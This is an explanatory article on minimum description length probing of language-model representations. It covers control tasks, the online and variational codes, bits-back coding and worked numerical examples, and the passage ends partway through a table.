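# Minimum description length probing

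## What does minimum description length probing measure, and why not just accuracy?

Minimum description length (MDL) probing measures how easily a classifier can recover some property of a text, such as the part of speech of each word, from the numbers inside a neural network. Such classifiers are usually scored by accuracy. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed scoring them instead by the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to somebody who already has the network's internal numbers, including the bits needed to describe the classifier. A low number means that the property is easy to extract.

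At each layer, a language model turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation. ELMo, a 2018 language model used in much of the early work, gives each word 1,024 numbers per layer. Above the bottom layer, those numbers depend on the neighbouring words, so "run" has different representations in "a long run" and "they run". Nobody can tell just by looking at the numbers whether they encode that the first "run" is a noun.

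A probe tests whether a network's word vectors contain information about a property such as part of speech. A researcher freezes the network, collects the vectors for words that human annotators have tagged with their part of speech, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the tag from the vector. The standard material is the Penn Treebank, a body of Wall Street Journal text with 45 tags (singular noun, past-tense verb, adjective and so on), whose usual training portion has about 40,000 sentences and 950,000 words. The probe may be linear, computing one weighted sum of the vector's 1,024 numbers for each tag, or it may be a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which puts one or two layers of "hidden" units between the vector and the tags. The researcher then runs the probe on sentences not used in training and counts how often it picks the right tag.

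Even if a probe is 97% accurate, the network may not have learned about parts of speech, as experiments in 2018 and 2019 showed.

### High scores where there is little to find

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time. The training tasks included predicting the next word, translating English into German and reproducing the input sentence. As a baseline, they also kept some LSTMs with their initial random weights. They then trained the same kind of part-of-speech probe on all the LSTMs.

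The best trained network, a language model that reads in both directions, reached 97.0%. The untrained networks reached 93.7% and 93.8%. Giving each word its most frequent tag, without using a network, scores 89.9%, so the untrained networks covered more than half of the distance between that baseline and the best model. They also beat every network that Zhang and Bowman had trained to reproduce its input. If we judged by accuracy, we would have to conclude that this training made the network worse at parts of speech than no training at all.

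Zhang and Bowman attributed the untrained networks' high accuracy to memorisation. An untrained LSTM's vectors still contain information about the words it reads, and a probe with nearly a million labelled words to learn from can memorise which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag. To check this, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word from a vector, and the untrained networks did better than all the trained ones. They also cut the labelled data for the tagging probes to 1%. Accuracy on the untrained networks' first layer then fell to 74.5%, well below the most-frequent-tag rule (81.8% with so little data), while the best trained network still reached 94.8%. The gap grew from about 3 points to about 20, although the networks had not changed.

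Researchers still have to guard against this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares sentiment probes on BERT, another language model, with the same probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of it, because a comparison with random guessing doesn't separate structure the model computed from structure already in the input.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained network and replaced the labels. In a control task, each word type (a distinct word in the vocabulary) gets one tag drawn at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. If "run" is assigned "preposition", every "run" in the corpus is labelled a preposition, whatever the sentence around it. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags according to their real frequencies, so the overall mix stayed about the same. Grammar doesn't help on such a task, so a probe can do well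 only by identifying the word from its vector and memorising that word's tag.

Probes turned out to be very good at this. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and measured it for several probes on ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
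| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Accuracy in the real-tag column barely changes. The large MLP scores 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on tags that Hewitt and Liang generated at random, so it is hard to conclude much from the 97.3%. On a second task, predicting which word each word attaches to in the sentence's syntactic tree, an MLP probe scores slightly higher on a random rule (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

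The same problem affects comparisons between layers, a major use of probes. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer is slightly more accurate because word identity, a strong clue to part of speech, is easier to extract there. If that is right, the accuracy figures don't show which layer represents parts of speech better.

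It matters that the random tag belongs to the word type. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task more loosely, as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which could mean a fresh random label for every occurrence. No probe, however large, could then beat chance on unseen examples, so the subtraction would not measure its capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang fixed one label per word so that memorising the labels would help on new sentences.

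Researchers first tried to solve this by limiting the probe by hand. Zhang and Bowman trained it on less labelled data. Hewitt and Liang tried that too, and also shrank the hidden layer to ten units and added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each of these methods worked for part-of-speech tagging at some setting. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, mostly didn't work, and on the two-hidden-layer MLP it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4. The settings that worked covered a narrow range, so researchers had to search for them.

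Searching for the right limits on the probe and its training data is annoying, but a deeper problem is that the result depends on the limits chosen. The untrained LSTM is 3 points behind when the probe is trained on all the labels and 20 points behind when it is trained on 1% of them, and neither figure is a more correct measure of the difference between the two networks. Voita and Titov proposed to stop adjusting the probe and the data, and to change the score to reflect how complex a probe and how much data the result required.

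### Sending the labels to Bob

The new score comes from an imaginary transmission problem that Voita and Titov adopted from *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018). Alice and Bob both have a list of representations x₁, …, xₙ, but only Alice has the correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. She wants to send Bob the exact labels in as few bits as possible. The score is the length of her message, called the codelength.

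The number of bits needed to encode a label depends on how probable Alice and Bob consider it. Suppose they agree that the next tag is a noun with probability 1/2, a verb with probability 1/4, and an adjective or an adverb with probability 1/8 each. They can write noun as 0, verb as 10, adjective as 110 and adverb as 111. None of these codewords is the beginning of another, so Bob always knows where one stops. The codewords are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, and each length is −log₂ of the tag's agreed probability.

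For any code of this kind, the sum of 2^(−codeword length) over all codewords is at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, and it means that a short codeword for one label forces longer codewords for others, much as a high probability for one label leaves less for the rest. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) also states the converse: any probability distribution Q yields a code whose lengths are −log Q, and that code is optimal to within one bit. An extra bit per label would matter here, since a good probe needs far less than one bit for most words. But Alice can encode the whole sequence of labels together, and Blier and Ollivier point out that rounding then adds at most one bit for the entire dataset.

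Now the probe comes in. Given a representation, a probe outputs a probability for each of the 45 tags. Suppose for the moment that Alice and Bob both have the probe. Bob can feed it the representation of the first word, get the same 45 probabilities as Alice, and so work out the same code for that word. Then they do the same for the second word. The probability of the whole label sequence is the product of the individual probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

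L(y₁…yₙ | x₁…xₙ) = −log₂ [ p(y₁|x₁) × … × p(yₙ|xₙ) ] = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

In "I want to find more, something bigger or deeper", an example from Voita and Titov's paper, the correct tag for "something" is noun. If the probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.5, encoding the label takes −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. At 0.9 it takes 0.15 bits. If the probe is confident in a wrong tag and gives "noun" only 0.01, it takes 6.6 bits. Accuracy counts the predictions at 0.5 and 0.9 equally, as one correct answer each, provided that no other tag has as high a probability.

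This formula is the cross-entropy loss, which standard classifier training already minimises. Anyone who trains a probe in the ordinary way is therefore already trying to shorten Alice's message. Software usually reports the loss in natural logarithms, averaged over examples, so multiplying by n and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the total in bits.

The probe's codelength is compared with that of the uniform code, which always gives each of the K possible labels probability 1/K. The uniform code uses log₂ K bits per label, or n log₂ K bits for n labels. With 45 tags, that is 5.49 bits per word. Compression is the uniform codelength divided by the probe's codelength. If Alice uses 0.25 bits per word on average, her compression is about 22.

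Blier and Ollivier's compression ratio is the inverse of Voita and Titov's, which can confuse a reader who moves between the papers. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the uniform code for the labels takes 199,000 bits and Blier and Ollivier's best code takes 4,100. They report a compression ratio of 0.02, where Voita and Titov's convention would give about 49.

### How much can the representation save?

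Some savings have nothing to do with the representation. Imagine a task with two labels, one of which applies to 90% of the examples. Alice and Bob could agree to use the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 every time and never look at a vector. The average cost would be 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per label, against 1 bit for the uniform code. That average is the entropy of the labels, written H(y):

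H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Label entropy measures how uncertain a label is to someone who knows only how common each label is. In this example, knowing those frequencies alone gives a compression of about 2.1, so on a task with imbalanced labels, part of the measured compression comes from the label frequencies rather than the representation.

The interesting saving is whatever Alice gains beyond H(y), and there is a ceiling on it. Write q for the true probabilities and p for the probe's. The average cost of a label under the probe's code is then

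E[−log₂ p(y|x)] = H(y|x) + E[KL(q ‖ p)]

H(y|x) is the uncertainty about the label that remains after making the best possible use of the representation. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average number of extra bits Alice sends because the probe's probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, so the average code length is at least H(y|x), and it can be shorter than H(y) by at most H(y) − H(y|x). This difference is the mutual information between labels and representations, I(y; x). It measures how much having the representation reduces uncertainty about the label.

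Suppose "run" is a noun half of the time and a verb the other half, so H(y) is 1 bit, and its representation reflects the context just well enough to identify the right tag in 90% of cases. The remaining uncertainty H(y|x) is then 0.47 bits, and the mutual information, which bounds the average saving per label, is 0.53 bits. Two probes with the same 90% accuracy can save different amounts. If a probe gives its preferred tag a probability of 0.9, Alice saves the full 0.53 bits per label. If it is overconfident and always gives 0.99, she needs 0.68 bits per label on average and saves only 0.32.

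### Paying for the probe

So far we have assumed that Alice and Bob share a probe. In practice Bob can't have it at the start, because Alice trained it on the labels he hasn't received yet.

This is more than a technicality. The ceiling on savings holds for a probe that the two of them fixed before anyone looked at the labels. If Alice may fit the probe to these particular labels first, a large enough one can memorise them all, put a probability close to 1 on each, and bring the sum close to zero. It can do that for random labels too. But the information hasn't gone away; it has moved into the probe's weights, and Bob doesn't have the weights. Alice has to get the probe to him somehow, and an honest codelength includes what that takes:

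description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe

The idea of adding these two description lengths is much older than probing. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing the model of a time series that minimises the number of digits needed to write the series down. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, applied this to neural networks to guard against overfitting. In their setup, a sender sees inputs and outputs, a receiver sees only inputs, and the sender must transmit the weights as well as the errors. Blier and Ollivier asked in 2018 how far deep networks compress the labels of image datasets when the description includes the parameters. Voita and Titov then replaced the images with frozen representations and the deep network with a probe.

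Rissanen, and Hinton and van Camp, used description length to choose a good model for given data. Probing uses it to compare representations, by keeping the labels the same and measuring how the codelength changes with the representation. The probe itself is of little interest.

Ordinary image classifiers can reach 100% accuracy on training data with random labels, so high training accuracy isn't evidence of learning. Blier and Ollivier trained a network on MNIST with a loss that included the number of bits needed to encode its weights, once with the true labels and once with random ones. With the true labels, the total code length fell below that of the uniform code, and about half of it was information in the weights. With random labels, the total settled at the length of the uniform code, and the weights contained no information. Memorising the labels would not have shortened the total,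 because writing them into the weights takes as many bits as sending them.

Control tasks are different because their labels do have a pattern. Each word type always gets the same tag, so Alice could send Bob a table with one tag per type. If a corpus of a million words has only 40,000 types, the table takes at most 40,000 × 5.49, or about 220,000 bits, compared with 5.5 million for the uniform code. A probe can therefore compress control labels by memorising them. But the table still takes many more bits than a handful of general rules about English, and the probe also has to work out which word each vector stands for. In Voita and Titov's experiments on ELMo, the random tags took more bits than the real ones at every layer, including one where the standard probe was more accurate on the random tags.

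Sending every probe weight as an ordinary 32-bit number would take Alice more bits than sending the tags without a probe. The one-hidden-layer MLP in the table above has a little over a million weights, which comes to about 34 million bits, while the uniform code for all the tags in the Penn Treebank's training portion needs only about 5 million. Voita and Titov use two more efficient codes. The variational code sends the weights only as precisely as the task requires, and the online code never sends them, because Bob trains an identical probe himself on the labels that have already arrived.

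Both codes measure "effort" in bits. If parts of speech have a clear structure in the representation, a simple rule captures them, so the probe takes few bits to describe. A small sample of labels is also enough to find the rule, so Bob's own probe becomes useful early and the remaining labels take few bits to send. If the structure is weak or absent, the probe needs many precisely set weights or a great many examples, and the message is longer. Voita and Titov observe that earlier researchers had been adjusting the size of the probe and the amount of labelled data by hand, which indirectly dealt with what the variational and online codes count, respectively.

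Codelength measures extractability, which is how easily a probe can learn the property from the representation. This makes it different from mutual information, even though mutual information limits the savings. Scrambling a representation in a complicated but reversible way leaves its mutual information with the labels unchanged, but the probe has to learn to undo the scrambling, which adds bits to the codelength. An untrained LSTM roughly fits this description, because it keeps much of the information about the words but in a form that is harder to use.

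"Easily" is meaningful only relative to a particular kind of probe and a particular code. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* explains that once the model is fixed, there is only one reasonable code for the labels, the −log₂ p code above. There is no such natural choice for the model, and the same model can be very long under one code and quite short under another. A codelength of 100,000 bits for ELMo therefore also depends on the labels, the probe family and the code, and comparing two representations makes sense only if Alice keeps all three the same for both.

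## How does the online code measure description length?

With the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, she and Bob train the same probe on all the labels he has received so far, and they use it to encode the next block. Blier and Ollivier applied this method to image classifiers under its other name, the prequential code (short for "predictive sequential"), and Voita and Titov adopted it for probing. It works as follows:

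1. Alice and Bob divide the n examples into S blocks, which end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n.
2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code, at log₂ K bits each, since Bob has no labels to train a probe on yet.
3. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the first t₁ examples.
4. Alice encodes the second block with the probabilities that this probe gives. Bob has the same probe, so he can decode the labels.
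5. Both train a new probe on the first t₂ examples, and Alice encodes the third block with it. They carry on until Bob has all n labels.

The codelength is the cost of the first block plus the loss on each later block under the probe trained on everything before it:

L_online(y₁…yₙ | x₁…xₙ) = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ p(yⱼ | xⱼ, θᵢ)

Here i runs from 1 to S − 1, θᵢ is the set of weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, and j runs over the labels of the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. The printed definition in Blier and Ollivier's paper starts the outer sum at 0, which would count nearly all of the first block twice, so their step-by-step algorithm is the better guide for implementation.

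Apart from the first block, every term is a loss on labels that the probe has not seen. A probe that has only memorised the earlier labels therefore doesn't help Alice encode the next ones in fewer bits, and if it is confidently wrong about them, she sends more bits than she would with the uniform code. A better code would not help much if the labels were random. Blier and Ollivier prove that if the labels are drawn uniformly at random, the chance that a code saves more than 11 bits on the entire dataset is below one in a thousand.

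### A worked example

Take 1,000 labels in 4 classes, so that the uniform code needs 2 bits per label, and divide them into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. A researcher wants to compare two representations, A and B, and measures these losses:

| Block | Labels in block | Labels the probe trained on | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
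| 1 | 100 | none (uniform code) | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.1 | 220 |
| 4 | 600 | 400 | 0.3 | 180 | 0.4 | 240 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 560 | | 820 |

The uniform code would take 2,000 bits for all the labels, so the compression is 3.57 for A and 2.44 for B. The property is easier to extract from A.

Suppose the researcher also trains one probe per representation on all 1,000 labels, and both reach a loss of 0.25 bits per label. By this measure, A and B are equally good. The 260-bit difference in their description lengths comes entirely from the earlier probes, which were trained on fewer labels. After training on 200 labels, the probe on A needs only 0.5 bits per label, while the probe on B needs 1.1.

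### Why Bob needs no weights

Bob can decode the labels only if his probe has exactly the same weights as Alice's. Training a network involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order in which the optimiser goes through the examples, but these come from a pseudorandom generator, which always produces the same choices from the same seed. Before Alice sends any labels, she and Bob agree on the seed, the architecture of the probe, the training procedure (including a rule for when to stop), the order of the examples and the block boundaries. If Bob then trains his probe in the same way on the same labels, he gets the same weights as Alice.

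For the online code, Blier and Ollivier allow any training procedure that uses the labels sent so far, including retraining from scratch with many passes over all of them. In practice, researchers train the probes, add up the losses and report how long the message would have been.

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a complete description of the data would also have to include the learning algorithm that Alice and Bob agreed on. If they use the same algorithm for every representation, this adds the same number of bits each time and doesn't affect the difference between two codelengths. It becomes an issue if Alice looks at the labels first and then picks the algorithm that suits each representation best. She can account for this by adding the bits needed to tell Bob her choice, which for ten algorithms is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

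### The area under the loss-data curve

This sum is an area on a plot of a probe's loss on unseen examples against the number of labels it was trained on. For A, the curve passes through 0.8 at 100 labels, 0.5 at 200 and 0.3 at 400. Each block is a rectangle whose width is the number of labels in the block and whose height is the loss per label, and the codelength is the total area of the rectangles. If each block held a single label, the tops of the rectangles would follow the curve itself.

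With larger blocks, the staircase usually lies above the curve because Alice keeps using an old probe even as more labels become available to improve it. Suppose she retrained A's probe once more, after 600 labels, and the loss dropped from 0.3 to 0.27. The last 600 labels would then take 60 + 108 = 168 bits instead of 180. The codelength would shrink even though the representation and the labels stayed the same, so codelengths are comparable only if the block boundaries are the same.

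The plot also suggests how to separate the bits that describe the probe from the bits that describe the labels. If Bob had the final probe from the start, he would need only 0.25 bits per label, or 250 bits in total, shown as a flat rectangle along the bottom of the plot. The area above it represents the extra bits Alice sends because he doesn't have the probe. Voita and Titov, like Blier and Ollivier before them, interpret this difference as the model cost, the part of the description length used to describe the probe. It is 560 − 250 = 310 bits for A and 820 − 250 = 570 bits for B. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the same area to estimate how complex a neural network's solution is.

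Part of this model cost comes from the size of the first block rather than from the representation. The first block contributes (2 − 0.25) × 100 = 175 bits to the model cost of either representation because Alice and Bob chose to send 100 labels before training anything, and this is more than half of A's 310 bits.

### How many probes does it take?

Alice and Bob could train a new probe after every label, but on the Penn Treebank they would need about 950,000 probes. Voita and Titov instead use larger blocks. The first block ends at 0.1% of the dataset, and each boundary after that is double the previous one, up to 3.2%. The remaining boundaries are at 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100%. This requires ten probes, the first trained on 0.1% of the labels and the last on 50%.

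Each training set is about twice as large as the one before it, so the ten sets add up to 100.05% of the dataset. If the probes need similar numbers of passes over their data, computing the online codelength takes about as much computation as training one ordinary probe on the full dataset. Retraining after every label would take around 475,000 times as much. A researcher who also wants the final accuracy or the model's share of the codelength has to train an eleventh probe on the full dataset, which roughly doubles the computation.

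Under this schedule, the probe trained on the first half of the labels encodes the entire second half, and the last three probes together encode 87.5% of the labels. So on a large dataset, the codelength mostly reflects how well probes do with plenty of training examples, which is one reason it depends on dataset size.

The early blocks are much smaller. On the Penn Treebank, the first block has 950 labels and takes about 5,200 bits to encode, roughly a twentieth of the 96,000 bits that Voita and Titov report for the first layer of ELMo. Their smallest dataset has 6,851 examples of 19 relations between marked words, and its first block has seven labels, so the first probe is trained without examples of most of the classes it has to predict.

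One version of the online code saves compute by avoiding retraining. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), which studies the fine-tuning of language models, uses the loss on each batch just before the model trains on it. Adding up these losses from the log of the first pass through the data gives the codelength. This codelength shouldn't be compared with one from probes that Alice and Bob have trained to convergence, because the model has trained on each earlier example only once when it encodes the next batch.

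### An earlier use on language tasks

In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) used the online code on language before Voita and Titov did. They used it to measure how quickly a system built on BERT or ELMo learns a new task. They fine-tuned BERT for each task, for instance, so the codelength reflects how fast the whole system learns rather than how fast a small probe learns from frozen representations.

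Their clearest result comes from SQuAD, a dataset of nearly 90,000 questions whose answers a system has to mark in a Wikipedia passage. They compared ordinary BERT with a BERT they had first trained on other tasks, including other question-answering datasets. The extra training raised the final F1 score, which measures the overlap between the marked answer and the correct one, only from 86.5 to 87.1, but it cut the codelength from 102,400 bits to 31,700. For ELMo, it raised F1 from 81.8 to 82.3 and cut the codelength from 113,000 bits to 54,500.

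Some of this drop comes from a change in the code. For the ordinary systems, Yogatama and colleagues sent the first 10,000 examples with the uniform code. The systems with extra training could predict answers before seeing any SQuAD example (BERT reached an F1 of 62.9), so their predictions were used to encode the first block too. Yogatama and colleagues name this as a major reason for the difference. The change is reasonable for measuring how much a system has already learned about a task, but a comparison of representations should treat the first block the same way for all of them.

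The absolute numbers are also hard to reconcile with the formula. On MNLI, where a system sorts pairs of sentences into three classes, Yogatama and colleagues report 89,250 bits for BERT with ten blocks of 40,000 examples. The uniform code for the first block already takes 63,400 bits, which leaves 0.07 bits per label for the other 360,000. But every wrong prediction takes at least 1 bit, because the correct label can't have a probability above 1/2 when another class is predicted. BERT would have to be right about 93% of the time, and a version they trained on all their tasks together scores 81.1%. Perhaps the units or the block sizes differ from the description. I am more inclined to trust the ordering of the systems than the totals.

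### Labels that nobody pays for

Yogatama and colleagues chose the training settings for each block using only earlier blocks, so that no label could influence the settings used to encode it. Voita and Titov are less strict and use a development set, a separate collection of labelled examples, to decide when to stop training. After each epoch (a full pass over the training data), they check the probe's loss on this set. If the loss hasn't reached a new minimum, they halve the learning rate, and after four such epochs in a row they stop.

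Bob needs the development set's labels to follow this procedure, but the formula doesn't include the bits needed to send them. The Penn Treebank's development set has 40,117 labels, and sending them with the uniform code would take about 220,000 bits. That is more than twice the codelength Voita and Titov report for ELMo's first layer.

Bob needs the development labels only to tell whether each epoch reaches a new minimum. Alice can send him that answer instead, using one bit per epoch, which takes far fewer bits than sending the labels. If each of the ten probes trained for 50 epochs, this would add 500 bits, or about 0.5% of the 96,000, so the missing bits are too few to matter much on the Penn Treebank.

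The effect on the early probes is a bigger worry. The first probe trains on 950 labels, but its stopping point depends on 40,117 others. Its loss is probably lower than 950 labels alone would allow, and the reduction may be larger for representations on which a probe overfits quickly. So the left end of the loss-data curve doesn't quite show how well a probe performs when labels are scarce.

Blier and Ollivier include the stopping time in Alice's message, although they were trying to solve another problem. A large network trained on few examples can need more bits than the uniform code, and the extra bits stay in the total. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, their best network beat the uniform code on new labels after 1,000 examples, but its running total didn't match the uniform code's until 5,000. They therefore let Alice choose, for each block, how many epochs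 of training to use (up to ten), and tell Bob her choice. This cut the codelength from 45,300 bits to 34,900, including the bits used to send her choices.

### The order of the examples

The codelength also depends on the order of the examples. Suppose the 1,000 labels in the worked example were sorted by class. After the first block, the probe would have trained on only one class and would learn to predict it every time. If it gave the second class a probability of 0.001, each label of that class would take about 10 bits until the next retraining, five times as many as with the uniform code. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (He and Lin, 2020) sends the MNIST digits in this way, all the zeros before all the ones, to study how networks forget. It encodes the images rather than the labels, but the model still has to start encoding each class before it has trained on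 any examples of it.

In probing, shuffling the data addresses the effect of its order. Donoway and colleagues note that when data is randomly shuffled, the order adds variance to the codelength but doesn't change its expected value. They recommend using the same order in all experiments being compared, or averaging over several orders.

Alice must also fix the order of the examples without looking at the labels. Otherwise she could sort them by class and tell Bob where each class ends. With four classes, Bob could then recover all 1,000 labels from three numbers, without using the representations. The order would contain the rest of the information about the labels, and the formula does not count the bits needed to send the order.

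### Does the message contain the probe?

Every bit that Alice sends encodes a label, and by the end of the transmission Bob can use the labels to train the final probe himself. Under the usual interpretation, the message contains the probe, and the 310 and 570 bits in the worked example measure the probe's size. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* calls this interpretation heuristic because Alice sends only labels, and proves a more precise statement.

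The theorem is about the regret, which is the online codelength minus the final probe's loss on the same training labels. This is the model cost described above. Measuring the description length of the weights requires a code for them, and the theorem uses one that depends on the training procedure. If we kept the representations fixed, repeatedly drew new labels from their true distribution, and trained a probe each time, some weights θ would come out more often than others. T(θ) is the probability of getting θ this way, and the description length of θ is −log₂ T(θ), so weights that training produces often have short descriptions.

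The proof takes only a few lines. Let q(y) be the true probability of the whole label sequence, p_θ(y) its probability under the final probe, and p_on(y) its probability under the online code, all given the representations. Let T(y|θ) be the probability that the labels were y, given that training ended at θ. The theorem assumes that p_θ(y) ≥ T(y|θ). Then

regret = log₂ [ p_θ(y) / p_on(y) ] ≥ log₂ [ T(y|θ) / q(y) ] + log₂ [ q(y) / p_on(y) ]

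If training is deterministic, the same labels always lead to the same weights, and Bayes' rule turns T(y|θ)/q(y) into 1/T(θ). Averaging over labels gives

E[regret] ≥ E[−log₂ T(θ)] + E[KL(q ‖ p_on)]

The first term on the right is the expected description length of the weights. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. If some randomness remains in training, the first term becomes the mutual information between the labels and the weights.

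So the regret is an upper bound on the description length of the weights, and only on average. It can be large because the final probe is complicated, or because the early probes predicted badly even though the final one is simple. The 570 bits for B show that learning its probe took more bits than learning A's, but not that B's final probe is more complex.

The assumption requires that someone who knows the final weights and the training recipe still lacks at least as many bits of information about the labels as the final loss, which is 250 bits in the example. This fails if the probe fits the labels poorly, because the final loss is then large, or if the labels can nearly be worked out from the weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* argues that the assumption holds in typical training, where many label sequences lead to the same weights, but nobody can check this directly for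 a neural network. There is some reason to doubt it, because changing a single label usually changes the gradients and, with weights stored as 32-bit numbers, may well change the last digits of the final weights. If every label sequence led to different weights, the weights would leave no uncertainty about the labels, and the assumption would hold only for a probe with zero loss.

The experiments in the same paper instead test a consequence of the theorem, which is that networks with larger regret should have a larger gap between performance on training data and on new data. Across image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between regret and this gap was 0.92. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, three of the 99 networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length. All three had underfitted badly, with training accuracy below 25%.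 The experiments didn't include probes on frozen representations, and such probes can be much further from a perfect fit than a large image network.

Donoway and colleagues define excess description length as the online codelength minus the final model's total loss on the same number of new examples, whereas regret subtracts its total loss on the training labels. If A's final probe had a loss of 0.25 bits per label on the training labels and 0.29 on new ones, its regret would be 310 bits and its excess description length 270.

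The regret includes everything the final probe has memorised, while the excess description length includes only what helps it predict labels it hasn't seen. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 random labels in 4 classes and the intermediate probes do no better or worse than chance, so the online code takes 2,000 bits. A large final probe can memorise all the labels and bring its training loss to zero, which makes the regret 2,000 bits. On new examples it still needs at least 2 bits per label, so the excess description length is zero, or negative if the probe is overconfident.

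## How does the variational code count the cost of the probe?

With the variational code, Alice sends Bob the probe as well as the labels. The more a weight's exact value matters for predicting the labels, the more bits she uses to send it. She trains a single probe on all the labels at once. The number of bits needed to send the probe is a separate term in the training loss, so it doesn't have to be estimated by subtraction, as it does with the online code.

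### Why not just send the weights?

The most obvious way to get a probe to Bob is the two-part code. Alice trains a probe, sends its weights θ*, and then sends the labels encoded with that probe:

L_two-part = L_param(θ*) − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ*)

For neural networks, the first term is usually enormous, as it was for the part-of-speech probe with its 32-bit weights. In an example from Blier and Ollivier, encoding a network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the uniform code uses for all the CIFAR-10 labels.

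Most of those bits are wasted, because small changes to a weight often make no difference to the predictions. Alice and Bob could agree on a prior α, which describes how probable each value of a weight is, and on a tolerance t to which Alice rounds the weights. Sending a weight w then takes about −log₂ α(w) − log₂ t bits. With a normal prior N(0,1), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight of 2 takes 14.2 bits at a tolerance of 0.001 and 7.5 bits at a tolerance of 0.1.

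A single tolerance has to be fine enough for the most sensitive weight in the probe, so Alice sends all the other weights too precisely. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits". They also noticed that with a normal prior and a fixed tolerance, the number of bits needed to send a weight depends only on its square, so the two-part code amounts to ordinary weight decay. To save more bits, Alice needs to find a separate precision for each weight during training.

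### Sending a distribution

In the variational code, training gives Alice a probability distribution β over the weights instead of one value for each. Usually β is a separate bell curve for every weight, with its own mean and standard deviation. A narrow curve means that the weight has to be close to a particular value, and a wide one means that many values would do. The distribution β is the posterior, since Alice arrives at it after seeing the labels, whereas she and Bob agree on the prior α beforehand. The codelength is

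L_var(y₁…yₙ | x₁…xₙ) = KL(β ‖ α) − E_θ∼β [ Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) ]

The first term, the model cost, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from earlier, here the average of log₂ β(θ)/α(θ) over weights drawn from β. It grows as training moves β away from the prior α. The second term is the average number of bits needed for the labels when Alice draws the probe's weights at random from β. Widening β usually makes the first term smaller, but it also makes the predictions noisier, so the labels take more bits. Alice chooses the β with the smallest sum of the two terms.

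It isn't obvious that Alice can send a probe for only KL(β ‖ α) bits. The justification is the bits-back argument, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to a 1990 paper by Wallace. Hinton and van Camp gave it its name. It assumes that Alice has something else to send Bob anyway, such as a compressed file, whose bits look random:

1. Alice trains the probe and gets β.
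2. She uses some bits of the file as her source of randomness to pick one precise value for each weight from β.
3. She sends these values to Bob, rounded to a very fine tolerance t, using a code based on the prior.
4. She sends the labels, encoded with the probe that has these weights.
5. Bob decodes the weights and then the labels. He now has all the data Alice trained on, so he runs the same training procedure and gets the same β.
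6. From β and the weights he received, Bob works out which bits of the file Alice must have used to pick them.

Bob has now also received part of the file, so those bits don't count towards the code length of the labels. Sending a weight took −log₂ α(w) − log₂ t bits, and picking it used −log₂ β(w) − log₂ t bits of the file. When we subtract the second number from the first, the tolerance t cancels, and the average of what remains is KL(β ‖ α).

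In a probing experiment, researchers only minimise the formula and report the result. The formula is the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which people maximise in variational inference, a standard way to approximate Bayesian calculations that are too hard to do exactly. Any variational inference method can therefore produce a codelength.

### What does one weight cost?

If the prior for a weight is N(0,1) and its posterior is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cost has a simple formula:

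KL = [ ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ² − 1)/2 ] / ln 2 bits

The table shows three posteriors, with Alice rounding to a tolerance of 0.01:

| Posterior of the weight | Bits sent (average) | Bits back (average) | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.1 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | 11.0 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
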